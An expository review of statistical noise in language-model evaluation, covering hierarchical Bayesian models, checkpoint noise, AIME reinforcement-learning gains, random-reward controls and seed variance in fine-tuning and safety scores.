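Tests of AI agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, often have small samples because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The results also have several layers. An evaluator may have a few attempts at each task, a few tasks in each subject area and several areas. A conventional analysis averages the attempts and then applies a t-test, so it ignores how many attempts each average contains and how much they varied.

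*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits one statistical model to all the layers at once. This hierarchical model assumes that the success rates in different areas vary around a common average, and estimates from the data how much they vary. It then pulls the estimate for each area towards the average, most strongly where there is least data, which statisticians call partial pooling. If an agent solves both of the only two tasks in an area, for example, its estimated success rate there will be well below 100 percent. Because the model is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for every layer. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

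The gain over simpler methods depends on the data. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a shorter account of the work, compared two AI models across several subject areas, and the hierarchical model found much the same differences as t-tests did. The hierarchical model was more useful on GAIA, an agent benchmark on which AI models solved some tasks every time and others never. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared four methods and measured how much their estimates moved when the amount of data changed. The hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort on an agent benchmark were four times less sensitive than those from a bootstrap over groups. That is encouraging, but an estimate that relies on an assumed structure will be stable even if the structure is wrong. Users also have to choose starting assumptions and check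 that the fitting procedure has converged, which a t-test doesn't require.

### Scores that swing during training

A large benchmark with a small standard error can still give an unstable ranking. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied benchmarks as tools for developers, who often train small models on several datasets and use the best one for a large model. They defined a benchmark's signal as the largest score gap between any two models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few training checkpoints, also divided by the average score.

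The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether the small models' ranking would hold for larger ones. Across benchmarks, its correlation with the share of correctly predicted pairs was 0.79, while signal or noise alone predicted little. Both parts matter because a 1-point swing in score can obscure a 2-point difference between models but has little effect on a 20-point difference. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, a one-billion-parameter model's score varied over a range of 1.7 points during its last 30 checkpoints.

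Heineman and colleagues cite BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, as a benchmark with low sampling error but large swings between checkpoints. Both can be true because the usual standard error assumes that luck is independent from one question to the next and so averages out over many questions. A training step changes weights that the model uses for every question. If the step makes the model slightly more likely to answer yes, many borderline answers can flip together, and scores on a longer test would swing just as much.

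Two remedies worked fairly well. Averaging scores over several final checkpoints raised the share of correctly predicted pairs from 68.9 to 71.3 percent for the average of all 30 benchmarks. Replacing accuracy with a continuous score, based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, improved predictions on 90 percent of the benchmarks. However, the continuous score is a proxy, because a model can assign the correct answer a higher probability without producing it more often.

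None of these methods can show that one training recipe is better than another, because only one model was trained with each recipe. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, significant differences occurred more often than the random choice of questions would produce, and on another they occurred less often. A significant difference between two checkpoints can therefore be real even when both came from the same recipe.

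## Reinforcement learning gains on the AIME maths test

In 2025, much of the evidence that reinforcement learning had improved a model's reasoning came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Each year's two papers together form a 30-problem benchmark. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a ten-point gain means three more correct answers.

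### Every model on the same software

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, examined how many published gains would remain if every model were tested under the same conditions. In the original evaluations, some teams averaged scores over 64 attempts at each question, while others made only one attempt. The teams also used different evaluation software, answer length limits and temperatures (the setting that controls how often a model departs from its most probable next word).

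Hochlehnert and colleagues ran all the models with the same program on the same type of rented processor, using the best settings they could find for each model. They used ten evaluation seeds for the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams (AIME'24 and AIME'25) and for AMC'23, a set of 40 easier contest problems. They used three seeds for three larger tests. The models were small open ones from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now out of date.

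They also measured how far a score could move when only one condition changed.

| What changed | Largest swing |
|---|---|
| Evaluation seed (20 runs per model) | about 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | about 15 points |
| Hardware (five computing clusters) | 8 points |
| Evaluation software (two programs) | 4.5 points |

The paper's text gives the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points, which is too high. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, which occurs when it has an even chance on every question. In the paper's results table, no standard deviation exceeds 9.0 points, and most of those for AIME'24 are below 5. The figure of 15 is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs, since 20 runs with a standard deviation of 4 points typically span about 15.

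Chance may also explain part of the hardware effect. Scores for a model called OpenRS-1.5B varied by 8 points across clusters, and those for a larger model varied by 6. If each cluster's figure was an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of about 6 points, five such averages would typically span 4 or 5 points even on identical machines. A span of 8 would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty, but a span of 6 would be unremarkable. The evidence on software is also thin. One of the two models tested scored 26.6 percent with both programs. The other scored 22.2 percent with one and 17.7 percent with the other, but each figure was an average of only three runs.

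Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, examined less obvious evaluation choices. Several versions of the AIME questions circulate online, and some leave out the code for the diagrams. Switching versions changed scores by up to 3.9 points. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, changing the order of the options or the position of the right answer usually changed scores by more than 5 points. Some evaluation programs always put the right answer first, which tended to raise scores.

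Zhu and colleagues also found that averaging 16 answers per question can fail if the program uses the same seed every time. It largely repeats the same answers, so the average still depends on one draw. They recommend choosing the number of runs from the measured spread in scores. For one small model on AIME'24, that meant 93 runs to get within a point of its long-run average (with 90% confidence). The experiments show that favourable settings can produce gains as large as many published ones. The paper's subtitle refers to "strategic overclaiming", but the experiments don't show that developers chose those settings on purpose.

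### Two gains worked by hand

Many of the retested models started from R1-Distill-1.5B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training a small model from Alibaba's open Qwen family on solutions from DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, R1. Other teams then applied reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured R1-Distill-1.5B at 28.7 ± 4.8 percent on AIME'24, where 4.8 is the standard deviation of ten runs. The standard error of the average is 4.8/√10, or 1.5 points.

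Open-RS2, one of the models trained from R1-Distill, scored 31.3 ± 7.7, which gives a standard error of 2.4. Its gain is 2.6 points, with a standard error of √(1.5² + 2.4²), or 2.9 points. The gain is only 0.9 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. DeepScaleR, also trained from R1-Distill, scored 37.0 ± 6.6. Its gain is 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, or 3.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.005).

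The same calculation for two more models, and for AIME'25, gives the following.

| Model | Gain on AIME'24 | In standard errors | Gain on AIME'25 | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 points | 0.9 | 0.4 points | 0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 points | 2.6 | 1.7 points | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 points | 3.7 | 4.7 points | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 points | 3.2 | 8.0 points | 3.7 |

A difference of 2.6 standard errors would be significant if it were the only comparison. But the results include nine models trained from this base, and correcting for nine comparisons raises the threshold to about 3.2 standard errors. At that threshold, STILL-3's gain is not significant on either test, and FastCuRL's is significant only on AIME'24.

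Using the standard deviation instead of the standard error makes this comparison too strict. One of the paper's figures compares the models' average gains with the spread of R1-Distill's individual runs, and the caption suggests that gains inside that spread are not significant. In Zhu and colleagues' 64 runs of R1-Distill, scores ranged from 20.0 to 43.3 percent. DeepScaleR is significantly better than R1-Distill on these questions, even though its average of 37.0 percent is well within that range.

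Those 64 runs averaged 31.2 percent, almost exactly Open-RS2's score. Zhu and colleagues separately estimated 29.1 percent from 93 runs. So the uncertainty about R1-Distill's score is nearly as large as Open-RS2's apparent gain.

All these standard errors cover only answer noise, the uncertainty in one trained model's accuracy on these 30 questions. Question noise is much larger here. With an accuracy of 28.7 percent, the total variance per question is 0.287 × 0.713, or 0.205. The spread between runs implies that answer noise accounts for 0.048² × 30, or 0.069. The remaining 0.136 is question variance, which gives a standard error of √(0.136/30), or 6.7 points. Ten runs reduce the answer noise from 4.8 to 1.5 points but don't reduce the question noise. A paired comparison would cancel some of the question noise.

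The evidence for DeepScaleR is stronger because its average score rose on all six tests, including by about 3 points each on two of the larger ones, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues had only one trained copy of each model, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. Their results support the claim that DeepScaleR is better than R1-Distill, but not that its training recipe would work as well if repeated.

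### Old questions and new ones

Reinforcement learning had larger effects on models that had not learned from R1's solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3 percent on MATH500, and three teams used reinforcement learning to raise its score to between 76.5 and 79.4. These gains were real but smaller than the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, since Qwen's own fine-tuned version scored 82.9.

Supervised fine-tuning also held up well. OpenThinker, which was trained on R1's written solutions, beat its starting model by 18.2 points on AIME'24 and 18.7 on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is the more mature method. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenThinker learned from a much stronger model, while the models trained with reinforcement learning had to learn from their own attempts.

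Several reinforcement learning gains on AIME'24 shrank or disappeared on AIME'25. The model LIMR beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.0 points on AIME'24 but trailed it by 0.9 on AIME'25. Oat-Zero's gain fell from 7.3 points to 0.1. The AIME'24 gains are averages of ten fresh runs, so lucky scores don't explain the drop. The improvement seems specific to the older questions.

One possible reason is that developers had used AIME'24 to choose between versions of their models, and so picked versions that happened to suit its 30 questions. Another is that the questions had leaked into the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem's text and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 6 of the 30 problems in AIME'24 and for none in AIME'25. On MATH500 it did so for 54.6 percent of the problems,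 compared with 3.8 percent for a model of similar size from Meta's open Llama family.

AIME'25 was also harder for these models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved fewer than three of its problems on average, so a modest improvement in skill might not show. The gains of OpenThinker and DeepScaleR show that improvement on AIME'25 was possible, but those models may have improved more in skill than the others. Each year's test has only 30 questions, and every model was tested on the same 60, so the pattern suggests overfitting to a reused test but doesn't prove it.

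Larger benchmarks have a related problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's official training questions raised test scores nearly as much as training on the test questions. Because training on the test questions added so little, a high score is weak evidence of which method would do better on different problems.

### Gains from random rewards

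In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random. If reinforcement learning works by rewarding right answers, this should teach the model nothing. They kept the training questions and the algorithm the same and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
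|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

On AIME'24, rewarding right answers raised the score by 15.3 points, while rewarding wrong answers or rewarding at random each raised it by 10.2. On AIME'25, which is newer than the model, rewarding right answers helped clearly more than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, generally improved little or got worse with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

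Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to something the model already did. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Of the solutions with code, 61 percent were correct, compared with 28 percent of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code above 90 percent. To test whether writing code caused the higher scores, they made the original model begin every solution with a statement that it would use Python. Its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same instruction lowered the scores of Llama and OLMo2 models.

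They then had to explain why random rewards would strengthen an existing habit. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out. But GRPO also uses clipping, which stops it from changing a word's probability further once it has moved up or down by a set fraction, such as 20 percent. Wu and colleagues give the example of a word with probability 0.85. The upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can take effect, and on average the word becomes more likely. For a word with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly balance.

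Clipping would therefore strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues turned it off, the gain did not reappear within 650 training steps, and scores in runs with other training seeds rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without clipping, did not.

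Wu and colleagues favour contamination as the main explanation, with random rewards helping the model retrieve answers it had memorised. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, while random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. This fits the contamination account, but long arithmetic expressions also differ from contest problems in other ways, including which of the model's habits help.

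The dispute continued into 2026. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and reports gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. It also notes that its training datasets are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, though the model may have trained on copies from elsewhere on the web. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, attribute such conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, regards the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

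### Baselines measured too low

Part of the gain may simply come from starting scores that were measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower starting scores than other evaluations of the same models. In some cases, the model's reported score after training was lower than its score before training in a better test setup.

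*Spurious Rewards* reports a starting score of 49.4 percent on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3. Prabhu was an author of both critiques, but two other teams also got about 64. Random rewards raised the score to 70.8, a gain of 21.4 points over the first baseline but only 6.5 over the second. The higher baseline is almost the same as the 64.4 that the untrained model reached when told to use Python. Much of the apparent learning could therefore come from getting the model to answer in a suitable way.

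A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique pointed out that this comparison mixes two test setups. A better setup might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, which would leave the gain as large as before. The critics agreed that someone should retest the trained models but said that, as far as they knew, the models had not been released. They defended the narrower point that a rise after training is not evidence of better reasoning if better settings alone can raise the score. The commenter concluded that the papers had too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false, which seems right.

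In their own replication, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's untrained models did much worse when the question came in the official chat format than as plain text. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement during training with the chat format only brought it back to its plain-text score.

### What a random-reward run can test

If the reward taught the model a skill, the gain should disappear when the reward carries no information about which answers are right. A random-reward run serves as a null model for testing this. It keeps the same starting model, training questions, number of steps, algorithm and test setup, and removes only the link between reward and correctness. Any gain that remains must have come from something else, such as learning the answer format or strengthening a habit the model already had.

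Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, while training with random rewards raised it by 21.4. The difference of 7.7 points is the part of the gain that depended on correct rewards. Comparing the two trained models also avoids the dispute over the baseline, because the starting score cancels out. With 500 questions and accuracy around 75 percent, the rule of thumb for paired comparisons gives a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the two models probably differ.

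However, one random-reward run is not enough. Shao and colleagues tried four reward probabilities, from 0.1 percent to 70 percent, and the gains varied between 15 and 20 points. A fifth run with no rewards changed nothing, because GRPO updates the model only when rewards differ within a group of answers. A claim about the recipe needs several training seeds for both the real reward and the random one, since the noise in the 7.7 points includes training noise from each.

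The subtraction also doesn't show how correct rewards work. With correct rewards, the share of solutions containing code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, whereas random rewards kept it high. Two runs can therefore make similar gains in different ways, and 21.4 of the 29.1 points need not have come from the changes that random rewards made inside the model.

If random rewards produce no gain, as with most of the Llama and OLMo2 models, the control supports the claim that correct rewards mattered. If they produce a large gain, this can tell us something about the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out how much performance further training can bring out without any feedback on correctness. It also reports training models on strings of random text. The results differed sharply depending on whether a maths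 instruction accompanied the text, so the prompt alone can provide information that the reward lacks.

### Later versions and newer papers

Shao and colleagues' own account became more cautious. The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, left the mechanism to future work. The February 2026 revision proposes clipping as the explanation and adds that random rewards can produce large gains without a genuine improvement in capability. The ICML 2026 version's summary for general readers recommends random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a standard control, along with tests on several model families.

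*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) proposes rewarding an answer's format and length without checking whether the answer is right. In response to the critiques, the paper added tests on questions published in 2025 and a run without clipping. The method still produced significant gains in that run, so the bias from clipping cannot fully explain this reward's gains.

Reporting is better in some 2026 papers. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* describes training a model to imitate the outputs it produces when shown its own most common answer. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) tested every method with the same settings and 32 answers per question, and chose their training settings on separate problems. They used a paired bootstrap over questions to estimate the uncertainty of each comparison, and reported variation between seeds in an appendix.

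They also report AIME'24 and AIME'25 separately, and the gains are again larger on AIME'24. Their method gained 7.0 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AIME'25, while the best run of reinforcement learning with correct answers gained 7.2 and 0.3. Difficulty is a less likely explanation this time, because the untrained model scored about the same on both exams (32.5 and 30.1 percent). But with 30 questions in each, noise from the choice of questions could still account for much of the difference. AIME'25 is also no longer a clean test, since it is older than the Qwen3 model they used.

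*SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports average gains of 1.4 to 2.4 points across seven benchmarks over rival methods for answering questions with a search engine. It still takes rivals' scores from the original papers where the test procedures matched, and it reports the variation between seeds only in an appendix. An average over seven benchmarks is less sensitive to chance than a score on 30 questions, but copying baselines brings back the differences in software, hardware and settings that Hochlehnert and colleagues had tried to remove.

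## One fine-tuning recipe run with three seeds

Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted language models that reason in Greek when the user writes in Greek. They fine-tuned several open models on Greek text, including about 59,000 worked solutions, and tested them on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. Their best version of Alibaba's Qwen model scored 76.5 percent, below the original's 77.2. They blamed the training data and spent several weeks building five more datasets, none of which helped. Then they ran one training recipe three times, changing only the seed.

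### A swing of 7.7 points

The seed set the starting values of the LoRA adapter and the order of the training examples. The data, the settings and the test questions stayed the same. The models always output their most probable next word, so sampling added no noise to their answers.

| Training seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
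| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The overall scores across the three seeds span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been attributing differences of at most 6.3 points to changes in data or recipe. The reruns overturned five conclusions they had already written down. One was that careful selection of training examples helped. Training on 15,607 examples chosen for the quality of their reasoning gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the same number chosen at random.

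The usual error bar would not have shown them how much the runs varied. They put the sampling error for a benchmark of this size at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is 1.7 points, well under half the standard deviation between runs. It also measures uncertainty from the choice of questions, which doesn't explain the differences between runs because all three models answered the same questions.

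Most of the difference between seeds 42 and 43 came from the logic questions, which make up a third of the overall score. The logic score fell by 20.6 points, which accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points lost overall. The model labels each logic statement as true, false or unknown, and the logic score is its average accuracy across the three types. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe a case in which a new seed cut the share of true statements labelled correctly from 84.7 to 17.3 percent and left the other two types unchanged. The model had started labelling true statements "unknown" instead. True statements make up a ninth of the overall score, so this change alone is enough to lower it by 7.5 points.

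Some other measures varied little between seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, which the original model had not done on any of the 1,000 questions, but this measure was at its maximum and so had little room to vary. The median length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability. It was between 132 and 152 words in the three runs, compared with about 1,010 words for the original model. Other measures of behaviour were even less stable than accuracy. For example, the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 percent.

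### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains n models with each of two recipes, and scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ. Each recipe's average has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all studies would miss it, so the design needs a margin. The margin is 0.84 standard errors for 80 percent power and 1.28 for 90 percent. If z_α/2 stands for the 1.96, z_β for the margin and Δ for the true difference, the requirement is

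Δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2((z_α/2 + z_β) × σ/Δ)²

Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated the number of runs required for 90 percent power, using their σ of 4.4 points. For their 6.3-point difference, n is 2 × (3.24 × 4.4/6.3)², or 10.2, so they would have needed 11 runs of each recipe. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points would have taken 40 runs of each, and their budget covered neither number.

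*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on one practitioner's experiments, uses the same formula with a σ of 5 points. Verma calculates that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per recipe, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. These figures assume 80 percent power, so they are not directly comparable with the Greek study's. The table gives both sets.

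| σ | True difference | Runs per recipe, 80% power | Runs per recipe, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 8 | 11 |
| 4.4 points | 3.2 points | 30 | 40 |
| 5 points | 5 points | 16 | 21 |
| 5 points | 3 points | 44 | 59 |
| 5 points | 2 points | 99 | 132 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. (One caption in the handbook suggests that three runs are enough to defend a 5-point gain. The table above that caption requires 16, which agrees with the formula.)

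Verma warns that σ must be the spread between independent training runs. The formula gives a meaningless answer if σ is instead the variation between checkpoints within one run or the sampling error of the benchmark.

The formula also treats σ as known. With three runs of each recipe, the researcher has to estimate σ from those six runs, and the multiplier for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.78. If the estimate were 4.4 points, the observed difference would have to be about 10 points to be significant.

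### Estimating the noise from three runs

Three runs give a very rough estimate of σ. If scores are normally distributed, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where s is the standard deviation observed in n runs. For three runs, the central 95 percent of that distribution lies between 0.0506 and 7.38. With s at 4.4 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for σ runs from 4.4 × √(2/7.38) = 2.3 points to 4.4 × √(2/0.0506) = 27.7 points. The interval narrows slowly with more runs.

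| Runs | 95% interval for σ when s is 4.4 points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 to 27.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 to 12.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 to 6.4 |

This makes the calculated number of runs just as uncertain. Detecting a 6.3-point difference would take 3 runs per recipe at the lower end of the first interval and more than 400 at the upper end. The Greek study shows that differences of a few points between single runs are unreliable in its setting, but its figure of 11 runs is only a rough guide.

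A low estimate of the standard deviation can also be misleading. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports three runs of a reinforcement learning recipe on a small Qwen model. The standard deviation across runs was 5.10 points on AIME, which has 30 questions, and between 1.0 and 3.2 on three other mathematics tests, but only 0.20 for the average score. If the average covers those four tests and they vary independently, its standard deviation should be about 1.6. Three runs would then give a figure as low as 0.20 less than 2 percent of the time, so high scores on some tests probably happened to cancel out low scores on others. For a second model in the same experiment, the same calculation gives 0.83, close to the measured 0.90.

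The same caution applies to one of Verma's suggestions, reducing σ instead of adding runs. Verma found that storing a model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format cut the spread between seeds about threefold. Because n depends on σ squared, the runs needed for one comparison fell from 56 to about 7. But the smaller spread may be due to chance. If two setups are equally noisy and a researcher runs each three times, one standard deviation will be at least three times the other in one case out of five.

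The chi-square interval depends on the scores being normally distributed, which may not be true of the Greek results. Two runs scored about 76 and the third collapsed, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect was an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation between seeds. If so, the useful number is the recipe's failure rate, and one failure in three runs is compatible with any rate from about 1 to 91 percent.

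### One trained model is one observation

We can learn a lot about a trained model from a thousand of its answers, but together they are only one observation of the recipe. Asking more questions doesn't change this, just as measuring one patient's blood pressure a thousand times wouldn't show how well a drug works on other patients.

By the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the standard error of the difference between two of the Greek models is about 1.4 points. The 7.5-point gap between seeds 42 and 43 is more than five standard errors, so a standard test would find the first model significantly better than the second. That finding would be correct, but both checkpoints came from the same recipe. A researcher who had also changed the dataset between the two runs would have credited the dataset with the improvement.

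This happened on a smaller scale in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*. With seed 42, raising the number of training examples from 2,000 to 2,348 cut the error rate by 1 percentage point (95% interval 0.1 to 2.0). The interval accounted only for variation in the choice of test questions, and the improvement disappeared with new training seeds.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to speak in a group conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.536, and training with two different reward rules gave 0.520 and 0.549. These differences were within the variation they measured across training seeds, so they declined to rank the three models.

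Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one accuracy effect that remained significant when they counted each trained model as one observation. Some of their recipes used only the worked solutions, while others added a second phase of training on ordinary conversations. Across 15 trained Qwen models, the six without the second phase averaged 73.6 percent and the nine with it averaged 66.7 percent. Randomly assigning the two labels to the 15 scores would very rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.0008). The 6.9-point gap is smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds, but averages vary less than single runs. With a σ of 4.4 points, the standard error of the gap is about 2.3 points.

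That evidence is weakened by the fact that the 15 models came from earlier experiments and were trained on different versions of the data. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared models only within the same data version, p rose to 0.125. That test allowed only 16 rearrangements of the labels, so p could not have been below 0.06. The order was reversed on OpenAI's open model, where each recipe was run once.

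### Training noise in other settings

Some recipes give much more consistent scores across seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write programs, with rewards that differed in how strict they were about slow code. They repeated three versions of the reward with three seeds each. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.5 points or less, with average scores of 61.7 ± 0.5 for one version and 61.6 ± 0.2 for another. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.0 points.

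These estimates also come from three runs each, and an observed value of 0.5 is compatible with a σ of up to 3.1 points. But if the three versions are equally noisy, pooling them lowers the upper limit to about 1.1. That is below the lower limit of 2.3 for the Greek study, so the two settings very probably do differ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that their figure may be high because their models send each word through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and different starting values could lead training to change different experts. They did not test a model without this design.

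Three runs can support a claim of a small gain when the noise is low. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares a new reinforcement learning method with GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks, using 32 answers per question and the same three seeds for both methods. The gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for a small model and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 for a larger one. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.4 to 0.6 points. With Verma's σ of 5, detecting a gain of this size would have taken dozens of runs.

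The noise also depends on the task and the measure, even for the same model. In Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs, the share of hard problems with a wrong answer or a crash had a standard deviation of 3.3 points under the strictest reward. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, with five seeds on 13 tasks. The standard deviation (which they call the variance) ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18.2 on another. Individual answers can also change when average accuracy is stable. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by only 0.24 points, yet two runs typically disagreed on about 5 percent of the questions.

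More training data does not reliably reduce the noise. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) examines whether speech models work equally well for different groups of speakers. Results varied more between seeds than between levels of compression in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of training audio, but in only 6 with 960 hours. Between 100 and 460 hours, however, the noise increased by a factor of 1.37. A researcher therefore can't safely borrow σ from another paper, or even from a smaller version of the same experiment.

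### Harmfulness after fine-tuning

Safety scores also vary between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measures harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfills. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained for four passes through a dataset of harmless instructions scored between 0.73 and 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

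Answer noise probably explains only part of that spread. Its standard deviation on 440 requests is at most 2 points, so noise alone would typically spread five scores over less than 5 points. A span of 9 suggests that the training seed mattered too, although the span is partly due to selection because it is the widest of twenty.

Fine-tuning made the models more harmful whatever the seed, but smaller effects can depend on the seed. Averaged over five training runs, the Llama models were more harmful with sampling than with greedy decoding, but a single run might have shown the opposite.

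Later safety studies show the same unevenness. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three recipes. The rate of harmful answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the rate at which models refused harmless requests differed by up to 8.0 points. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of the same defence against harmful fine-tuning had harm scores of 24 and 32 before the attack, a gap as large as several of the differences between competing defences. Their refusal rates after the attack were 20 and 40 percent, but that difference came from two responses, and more training runs would not make up for such a small test.

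More runs also would not settle which benchmark to trust. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics was less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench, the source of the 440 requests above, but more harmful on another benchmark.

### A preregistered result with one run per arm

Kirouane and Petrocheilos later used reinforcement learning to fix a fault in the Qwen model they had released. The model left 24.1 percent of its answers to Greek questions without the final line that the prompt asked for. Before training, they preregistered the experiment, fixing its rewards, measures and decision rules in writing. They would claim success only if the failure rate fell below 10 percent, and would withdraw the claim if a control trained with random rewards, which give no useful feedback, improved as much.

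Failures fell from about 1,240 of 5,156 questions to about 130, or 2.5 percent, far more than sampling noise in the questions could explain. The control ended at 22.1 percent. Two more runs with extra reward terms ended at 5.6 and 2.8 percent.

An effect this large needs little statistical support, at least for this checkpoint, even though each version had only one training run. The failure rate ranged from 3 to 41 percent in the three-seed experiment, but those models had each learned the format from scratch, whereas all the reinforcement learning runs started from the same checkpoint. The relevant noise is therefore what reinforcement learning adds. It appears to be small, because the three rewarded runs finished within about 3 points of each other and the control moved by only 2. The reward also targeted the format directly. It is less certain how much the method would help a different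 checkpoint, since a model like the one from seed 44, which failed 3 percent of the time, would have almost no failures to fix.

The smaller effects in the same experiment are harder to judge. Accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos claimed no gain because their preregistered rule discounted any change within 7.7 points. That threshold came from a different kind of training, so it may be too high here. They also rewarded one version for obeying instructions to reason in English about a Greek question. Its compliance rose from 44.8 to 53.9 percent, short of the 15-point rise they had required to call the behaviour trainable. They had only a single run, so they could not tell how much of the 9-point rise would reappear under another seed.

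## Emergent misalignment across seeds and question sets

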